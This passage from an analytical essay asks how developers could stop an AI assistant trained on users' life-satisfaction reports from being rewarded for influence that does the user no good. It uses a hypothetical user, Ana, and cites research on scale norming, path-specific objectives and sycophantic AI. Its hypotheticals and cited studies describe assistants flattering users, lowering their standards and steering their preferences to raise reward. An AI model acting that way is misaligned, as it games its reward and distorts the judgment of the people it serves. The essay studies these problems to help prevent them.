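This works only if Tom remembers how satisfied he was. If he instead judges last year's life by his new, lower standard, he will again say 8, because his life was the same then. Easterlin thought that people do something like this, judging the past circumstances they remember by their current aspirations. Prati and Senik work out how satisfaction would have changed if rescaling were the right explanation, but they don't claim to rule out Easterlin's.

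In 1959, Americans rated their lives at an average of 6.58 on Cantril's ladder. In 1964, Americans recalling their lives five years earlier gave an average of 5.92. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 points of the difference to faulty memory, which leaves about half a point for the change in the scale. After linking such corrections up to 2008, they estimate that satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale only moved up, and rose to about two and a half times its 1959 level if the scale only stretched. In the second case, the average American in 2008 would be at 17.2 on the 0 to 10 scale of 1959.

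A small error repeated at every link could add up over fifty years. To estimate the memory error, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives, and two weeks later to recall where they had stood. They assumed that the average error is the same after five years as after two weeks. In support, they found that 557 British people recalled their incomes from two years earlier about as accurately as those from one year earlier. But income is easier to check than satisfaction, and people may believe that their lives tend to improve. Prati and Senik still found a rise when they assumed a memory error five times as large. In a separate analysis of more than 27,000 people in a British survey, Prati found that the changes people perceived were often inconsistent with their yearly answers, and identified memory errors that distort such comparisons.

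The correction can also make the present look worse. Ukrainians gave about the same average answer in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But they remembered their earlier lives as much better, and Prati and Senik estimate that satisfaction had fallen by about two steps. People in a war were plausibly worse off than their answers indicated, but the basic life satisfaction theory implies that their wellbeing had not fallen if they had come to expect so little that they sincerely judged their lives to be going as well as before.

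Prati and Senik also checked their measure against what 990 British people said about the past year. The change in people's ordinary answers, given a year apart, had a correlation of 0.34 with whether they said they felt better or worse about their lives than a year before. For the corrected change, the correlation was 0.53 or 0.60, depending on how the scale was assumed to change. This is weaker evidence for the correction than it looks, because the test mostly compares two versions of the same recollection, given in the same interview. If the scale only shifts, the corrected change is today's answer minus the remembered one, apart from the small allowance for memory.

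The correction may remove real changes in people's standards, such as those that follow having a child. In German data from the 1980s, new parents' reported satisfaction fell by 0.15 points. After the correction, it rose by 0.20 points if the scale had stretched, and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 if it had shifted. Prati and Senik note that a birth can change what people think the best possible life contains. A father who now can't imagine a good life without his daughter has changed his standard for a good life, not just his use of the scale.

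### Numbers that predict who leaves

Some researchers, including Mark Fabian, call changes in the meaning of the numbers scale norming. People's lives could improve for years, in their own judgment, while their answers stayed the same. A government relying on those answers would then conclude that nothing had helped. Prati and Senik describe a possible example. New Zealand admits some migrants by lottery, and those who won had much higher real incomes and reported a higher position than before they moved. Yet they did not report higher wellbeing than applicants who had lost. The researchers who studied the lottery attributed this to a change in how the winners used the scale, though the winners may also have begun to compare themselves with richer neighbors.

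Fabian et al. (2024) discuss a related dispute about whether the steps on such scales are equally far apart. They cite Liddell and Kruschke (2018), who reviewed articles in three leading psychology journals and found that all those that used data from ordered answer categories analyzed them with methods that assume equal steps. This assumption can bias the results.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, agree that the numbers are "made-up", but find that they predict what people do. Using about 700,000 observations from Germany, Britain and Australia, they compared people's ratings of their jobs, partners, neighborhoods and health with whether they later quit, separated, moved or went to hospital. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to do these things, in a nearly straight-line relationship. Scientific American's *How People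 Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting.

This would be hard to explain if people chose numbers arbitrarily. The straight line is also some evidence that the steps are about equal, if the chance of leaving rises steadily with dissatisfaction. But the finding is compatible with a lot of scale norming. If everyone in a country became a tougher grader by one point over twenty years, the people with the lowest numbers would still be the most likely to leave in any given year.

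*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* compares surveys that asked nearly the same life-satisfaction question. African countries scored 1.8 points higher on average in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup World Poll. People's standards are unlikely to differ that much depending on which survey they answer. The relationships between people's circumstances and their answers were more stable across surveys than the rankings were. The answers may therefore be good enough to find out whether unemployment makes people dissatisfied, but still be a poor guide to whether a country, or Ana, has become more satisfied since the last survey.

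Behavior could still help to tell changed standards from changed use of the scale, because people presumably act on what they think of their lives rather than on the number they would give. If Ana has stopped minding her long commute, she should be less likely to look for work nearer home. If she has only started to call a decent life a 7, she should keep looking as much as she did in January. With many users, a researcher could check whether people whose answers had risen from 5 to 7 now behaved like others who answered 7 or still behaved like those who answered 5. The comparison assumes that nothing else has changed how readily they act. Someone who has lost confidence may stop applying for jobs even though she dislikes her current one as much as ever.

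## What an AI designer must assume to penalize report-only influence

Suppose the company that trains Ana's assistant wants to stop rewarding it for changes that do her no good. Until now the reward for each of its actions has been the resulting rise in her life-satisfaction report. The developer could subtract the part of the rise that comes from report-only influence:

reward = rise in report − report-only part

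An action that changed only the report would then earn nothing. A stricter developer could subtract more, so that such an action earned less than doing nothing. Either way, someone has to estimate the report-only part, which requires assumptions about both wellbeing and Ana.

### The assumptions

The developer needs:

1. A theory of wellbeing. Without one, the developer can't say which influences leave Ana's wellbeing unchanged.
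2. A judgment that exists apart from the answer. If Ana forms a view of her life only when the question appears, she has no earlier judgment for a polite 7 to misstate.
3. A rule for which changes of judgment count. The developer might count them all, or only those that leave Ana with an informed judgment of her own.
4. A line between standards and scale use. Ana may think better of her life, or she may have started to give the same opinion a higher number, and the training data contain only the numbers.
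5. A policy for disputed routes. The company will have to train the assistant before philosophers agree about wellbeing.

A life satisfaction theorist needs everything on this list. A hedonist doesn't need an account of judgments, but has to assume that Ana's feelings exist apart from what she says about them and that the assistant hasn't changed how she describes them. A desire theorist needs to know what Ana wants and whether to count desires she got from the assistant. An objective-list theorist needs a list of goods and some way of weighing them.

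### Dividing Ana's two points

To see how much the theory matters, suppose the developer somehow knows how much each route contributed to Ana's rise from 5 to 7. The figures are invented.

| Route | Part of the rise |
|---|---|
| Better circumstances (the job and the treated back) | 0.6 |
| False belief about the novel | 0.3 |
| Lower standards | 0.5 |
| Good mood when answering | 0.2 |
| New scale use | 0.2 |
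| Courtesy | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The developer can now add up the parts that reflect a change in Ana's wellbeing.

| Theory | What counts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Basic life satisfaction theory | Circumstances, false belief, standards | 1.4 |
| The same, if the mood-colored judgment counts | The same, plus mood | 1.6 |
| With Sumner's authenticity conditions, if the new standards are Ana's own | Circumstances, standards | 1.1 |
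| With Sumner's conditions, if they are not | Circumstances | 0.6 |
| Desire theory that requires desires to come true | Circumstances, and perhaps standards | 0.6 or 1.1 |
| Desire theory that requires only belief | The same, plus false belief | 0.9 or 1.4 |
| Objective-list theory | Circumstances, if they bring goods on the list | At most 0.6 |
| Hedonism | Whatever changed how her life feels | Unknown |

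Mood matters to the basic theory because Ana's cheerful judgment counts when she answers but adds almost nothing to her average for June.

The 0.6 figure with Sumner's conditions assumes the developer can judge Ana's life in June by her January standards, although Sumner would say her wellbeing was undefined.

A desire theorist who counts the 0.6 assumes that Ana wanted the job and the treatment. Whether to add the 0.5 for standards depends on whether her desires changed too. If she has become content as an employee but would still rather run her own firm, her standards have fallen but her desires haven't changed, so the 0.5 doesn't count. If she has stopped wanting a firm, it counts only if losing a frustrated desire, or gaining one that her life already satisfies, is a benefit. Including both the standards and the false belief brings the total to 1.4, the same as on the basic life satisfaction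 theory. Plant would expect this, since he thinks that life satisfaction theory is really a desire theory.

An objective-list theorist might count less than 0.6, because a job nearer home is good for Ana mainly as a means to other things. If she spends the time she saves alone and bored, the job may have brought her nothing on the list. The figure also leaves out pleasure, which most list theorists count as a good and any of the changes could bring.

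Under hedonism, the developer can't get a figure from Ana's report, because it doesn't record how her days feel. Treating her back may add only 0.2 to her answer while making every morning more pleasant. Lowering her standards may add 0.5 even though she thinks about them only once a week. The developer would have to measure her feelings separately.

All these figures are shares of the rise in Ana's report, not amounts of wellbeing. A list theorist and a desire theorist could agree that 0.6 of the 2 points reflects a real improvement but disagree about how much better off she is. The shares also can't show that a change did harm. Subtracting the 0.3 for the false belief removes the reward for flattery, but if Hooker is right about self-knowledge, the flattery may have made Ana worse off, and the developer should penalize it.

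The effects of the routes may also not simply add up. Suppose the better circumstances alone would have raised Ana's answer by 0.4 and the lower standards alone by 0.3, but together they raised it by 1.1, because an ordinary job impresses her more now that she has stopped comparing herself with her university friends. Dividing the extra 0.4 equally gives the 0.6 and 0.5 in the table, but the developer could also assign all of it to the job or all of it to the standards, and no measurement would settle which division is correct.

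### Lowering her standards or helping with the job

The choice of theory affects which actions training makes more common. Suppose the assistant can spend the spring either lowering Ana's standards, which would raise her answer by 1.5, or helping her find a better job, which would raise it by 0.9.

| How the developer calculates the reward | Lowering her standards | Helping with the job |
|---|---|---|
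| The whole rise | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Basic life satisfaction theory | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Sumner's conditions | 1.5 or 0 | 0.9 |
| Desire theory, if her desires stay the same | 0 | 0.9 |
| Objective-list theory, leaving pleasure aside | 0 | Up to 0.9 |

On the basic theory, the penalty has nothing to subtract, so training still favors lowering Ana's standards. On a list theory, the penalty reverses the order, and training disfavors lowering them. With Sumner's conditions, the order depends on how the assistant changed her standards. Hidden steering she would reject if she knew about it earns nothing, while help she asked for may earn the full 1.5.

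A developer who has chosen to discount lower standards must also be able to detect them. Lowering Ana's standards earns 1.5 if none of the effect is detected, while helping with the job earns 0.9. If the detection method catches a third of the effect, lowering her standards still earns 1.0. The method has to catch over 40% before helping with the job earns more. A method that catches 60% in a trial may catch less later, because training will favor whichever ways of lowering standards it misses.

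A developer who is unsure about the theory can't just weight the rewards by probability, because that treats a point on one theory as worth the same as a point on another, and the figures aren't amounts of wellbeing. For example, with a 70% chance that the basic theory is true and a 30% chance that lower standards do no good, lowering them would have an expected reward of 1.05, which again beats the job, but only if points on the two theories are comparable.

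### Removing the incentive

A developer could try to calculate the reward so that influence through some routes never increases it, instead of estimating a penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an AI system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their examples include a person's political beliefs. The method is meant to train a system that has no incentive to use the delicate part as a means to something else.

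Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a machine that fetches ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary system learns to push the person into the river and take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate every reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the system goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the system takes the short way, because it can still respond to a change that it had no incentive to cause.

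For Ana, the developer could treat her standards as delicate. With f for scale use and g for the way she compares her life with her standards, the reward would depend on:

f(g(life in June, standards in January))

A better job still raises this number by 0.9. Lowering her standards doesn't raise it at all, because the calculation uses the old ones.

The simplest version is to keep the January standards. Farquhar and colleagues think it is more principled to simulate what would have happened if the system had followed a trustworthy default policy. Ana might have given up her plan for a firm by June anyway, in which case the developer would use the standards she would have reached on her own, which someone has to predict.

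No experiment can check the prediction fully, because the developer can never observe Ana with both the life she has in June and the standards she would have had if the assistant had done something else. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify effects like this when they unfold over more than one step, though the effects can be calculated in a simulation. They also warn that psychological states are hard to observe.

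Removing an incentive doesn't always prevent the change, either. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. An assistant with no incentive to lower Ana's standards might still lower them, for example by being consistently cheerful about modest plans.

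### When the delicate state is also the goal

Ana's judgment of her life fits the definition of a delicate state at least as well as her standards do. Nobody at the company can say what she ought to think of her life, and the assistant could easily influence her judgment. But on a life satisfaction theory, that judgment is also her wellbeing.

Suppose the developer calculates the reward as if Ana's judgment of her life were still what it was in January. The new job then adds no reward, because a better life raises her report only by making that judgment more favorable. Changes in scale use and courtesy are still rewarded, because they can raise the report without changing the judgment. The method therefore rewards report-only influences but nothing that a life satisfaction theorist values. If the developer also holds scale use and courtesy fixed, no action is rewarded.

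A basic life satisfaction theorist should therefore treat only scale use and courtesy as delicate. This takes 0.4 off Ana's two points and leaves the full reward for lowering her standards. Someone who accepts Sumner's conditions would want to keep some routes to her judgment, such as good reasons she has thought over, and cut others, such as steering she doesn't notice. But a single conversation about gratitude can both give her a reason and change how she feels, and the developer can't easily tell which changed her mind. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI system's moral advice less often when it came with bad justifications, which is some evidence that reasons matter.

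The difficulty is smaller for theorists who don't identify wellbeing with the judgment. A hedonist could treat Ana's judgment as delicate and reward the assistant for making her days more pleasant, provided the developer measured her feelings some other way. But the calculation would leave out the pleasure of being satisfied with her life, which a hedonist would also count.

### Which Ana should decide?

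In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues later studied the more general problem of training a system to serve people whose preferences it can change. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up truly satisfied with her fast food, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

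Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's evaluations should set the reward, and find that all of them either permit influence that seems wrong or are too cautious to be useful. Several resemble positions in the philosophical debate. For example, the basic life satisfaction theory is similar to the rule that adds up the person's evaluations of each moment, as made at that moment. Carroll and colleagues apply this rule to Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and, once converted, values each further exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so the system does best by converting him, even though he was strongly against it at the start.

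Using only a person's first evaluation would protect Bob, but it would also prevent people from correcting a mistaken one. If Ana had started out believing that she deserved very little, an assistant that followed her January standards would keep acting on that belief.

Carroll and colleagues list Farquhar and colleagues' method among approaches that use the evaluations a person would have had without the system's influence. They object that this gives up on helping people reach better values than they would have reached alone. It can also serve a person badly. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that goes by his present ambition will keep urging him to become one, however unhappy he is.

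The timing of the reward also matters. A system that learns only from immediate reactions can't gain reward from influence that takes months, but it may learn tricks that people later regret falling for, as recommendation systems have with clickbait. If the assistant's reward depended on the answer Ana gives right after a chat, jokes would be an effective way to raise it. The delayed follow-ups that Anderson and colleagues propose would make jokes less effective, but they would give the assistant time to increase its reward by slowly lowering her standards.

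### Four policies

A developer could commit to one theory of wellbeing. The penalty would then have a definite meaning, and critics could say exactly what they disagreed with. But a mistake in the theory would affect every user, including those who hold a different one. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with choosing one set of values as correct if it leads to good behavior, but they think such a set is hard to find for complex settings. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what a wellbeing mode is optimized for. Disclosure would at least let Ana decline an assistant whose makers counted her lower standards as a success.

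A more modest policy is to penalize only influence that is report-only under every theory. Scale use and courtesy, which account for 0.4 of Ana's two points, qualify if neither has made her feel better or think better of her life. Nearly everyone could accept this penalty, but it would leave the rewards for flattery and lowering standards in place. If the assistant could choose between lowering Ana's standards and helping with the job, it would still get more reward for lowering her standards.

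The developer could reverse the rule and reward only what every theory counts as a gain. That is at most the 0.6 for better circumstances, and a hedonist would accept even this only if Ana's days felt better. The remaining 1.0, for the false belief, the lower standards and the good mood, is in dispute. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule based on the preferences of the different selves a person could become, rather than on different theories. A system may act only if none of those selves would rather it had done nothing. They admit that doing nothing may often be the only option that passes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) call the rule highly conservative and think it would become trivial without a further way to evaluate changes in preferences.

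Penalizing all influence on judgments would be stricter still. It would punish the assistant for finding Ana a job, since she judges her life more favorably because of it. To avoid this, the developer would have to penalize only influence on her standards, but that would still punish the assistant for helping her stop minding about the firm when she had asked for that help. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, one of which requires a system to leave a person's evaluations exactly as they would have been without it. In most of their examples, this rule allows the system only to do nothing.

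Kanwal and Tran think it is implausible that AI systems could avoid influencing people's preferences, and would set limits on the influence instead. One limit concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as momentary wants, goals and lasting values. If D measures the conflict at each time t, a system must keep the total below some tolerance ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

The number γ is at most 1 and can give less weight to later conflict. Another limit concerns how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently.

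Both limits would catch some bad outcomes, but Ana's case could pass them. Her plan for a firm conflicted with the quiet evenings she chose, and the assistant could reduce that conflict equally well by talking her out of the plan or by helping her carry it out. Kanwal and Tran prefer to revise a goal so that it supports a person's deeper commitments, but the formula measures only the amount of conflict. And when Ana looks back in June, she does so with preferences the assistant helped form.

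The fourth policy is to let users authorize changes in advance. The assistant may lower Ana's standards only if she asks for help to stop minding about the firm. Some people would never agree to this. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, mainly because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias. Asking permission answers the concern about decisions fairly well, but the assistant could still be biased after someone had agreed to its help.

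Authorization can also become outdated. When Alice asks for help with her diet, she tells the assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Then she asks for fast food and tells it to ignore the earlier instruction. Her first request was informed and sincere, and the second may be too. A developer could require a waiting period before she can cancel an instruction, but then her earlier instruction would override her later one during the wait.

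Permission doesn't make a change beneficial, either. A list theorist can agree that the assistant did nothing wrong by giving Ana the help she wanted and still think her higher answer reflects no gain in wellbeing. If authorized changes also earned a reward, training would favor conversations that led users to authorize them.

The most defensible course is probably to penalize scale use and courtesy, give no reward for the disputed 1.0, and still allow the assistant to change people's standards when they ask. The assistant could then help Ana give up her plan, but training would not favor steering her toward that. This isn't neutral between theories, because training would favor an action that earns 0.9 over one that earns nothing. A basic life satisfaction theorist would object that the assistant was learning to provide the smaller benefit. But failing to reward something good seems less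 dangerous than rewarding an assistant for making millions of people expect less.

### What existing studies can tell apart

All of these policies require measurements. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults for a randomized trial. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice.

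The researchers combined answers to many questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with plausible values from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. People reported changing what they did, but on this measure they were no better off than the control group, who had chatted about gardening.

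The design separates some of the routes. The control group shows what an agreeable chat does by itself, and the delay gives a passing mood time to fade. But a single self-report score can't distinguish better circumstances from lower standards, or either from a wish to please the researchers. In both groups, people who followed the advice reported greater gains in wellbeing than those who didn't. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because participants thought they were expected to.

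Flattery has clearer effects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The news site The Decoder describes one case from the research. Someone asked whether it had been all right to leave their trash hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said visitors should take their trash home because there were no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

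Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people thought they were in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model. The table compares participants who got flattering replies with those who got more critical ones.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
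| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

This is good evidence that the same replies can both earn better ratings and distort people's judgment. The evidence for distortion is stronger in the imagined disputes, because the researchers had an outside opinion about who was wrong. In the real conflicts, they knew only that flattery had changed people's minds, and a few of those people may have been right. Neither experiment measured wellbeing, so a hedonist would still want to know whether being told they were right made participants feel better, and whether they later lost friends over it.

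A developer can't assume that people's ratings of an AI system will match its effect on their behavior, because either can vary without the other. In *People prefer AI to human advice*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without any advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. When an AI system related its argument to a person's own situation, people's behavior changed, but the researchers detected no change in how they evaluated the system, although participants said they felt more influenced by it. Asking Ana whether she trusts her assistant would therefore reveal little about its effect on her, but asking whether it has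 influenced her might help.

The conversations themselves are also evidence. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, note that surveys may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. So they ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or a chatbot's use of pet names. A similar classifier could look for unearned praise of Ana's novel, or for remarks about what numbers other people give. It would detect the method of influence but not its effect on Ana. That may be enough for flattery, since a developer can penalize praise for being false without first deciding whether it made her worse off.

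To estimate the effects, the company could randomly vary several things across its users, as Luettgau and colleagues did with how personal, cautious and specific the advice was. To help measure the effect of courtesy, an outside researcher could ask half the users the life-satisfaction question, and the assistant could ask the rest. To help measure the effect of mood, half could answer at random times instead of straight after a chat. Half could also get franker opinions of their work.

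If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points. A company with millions of users could easily manage that. The effect of changed standards would still be hard to isolate, because a conversation about gratitude that lowers someone's standards may also cheer them up and remind them to call a friend.
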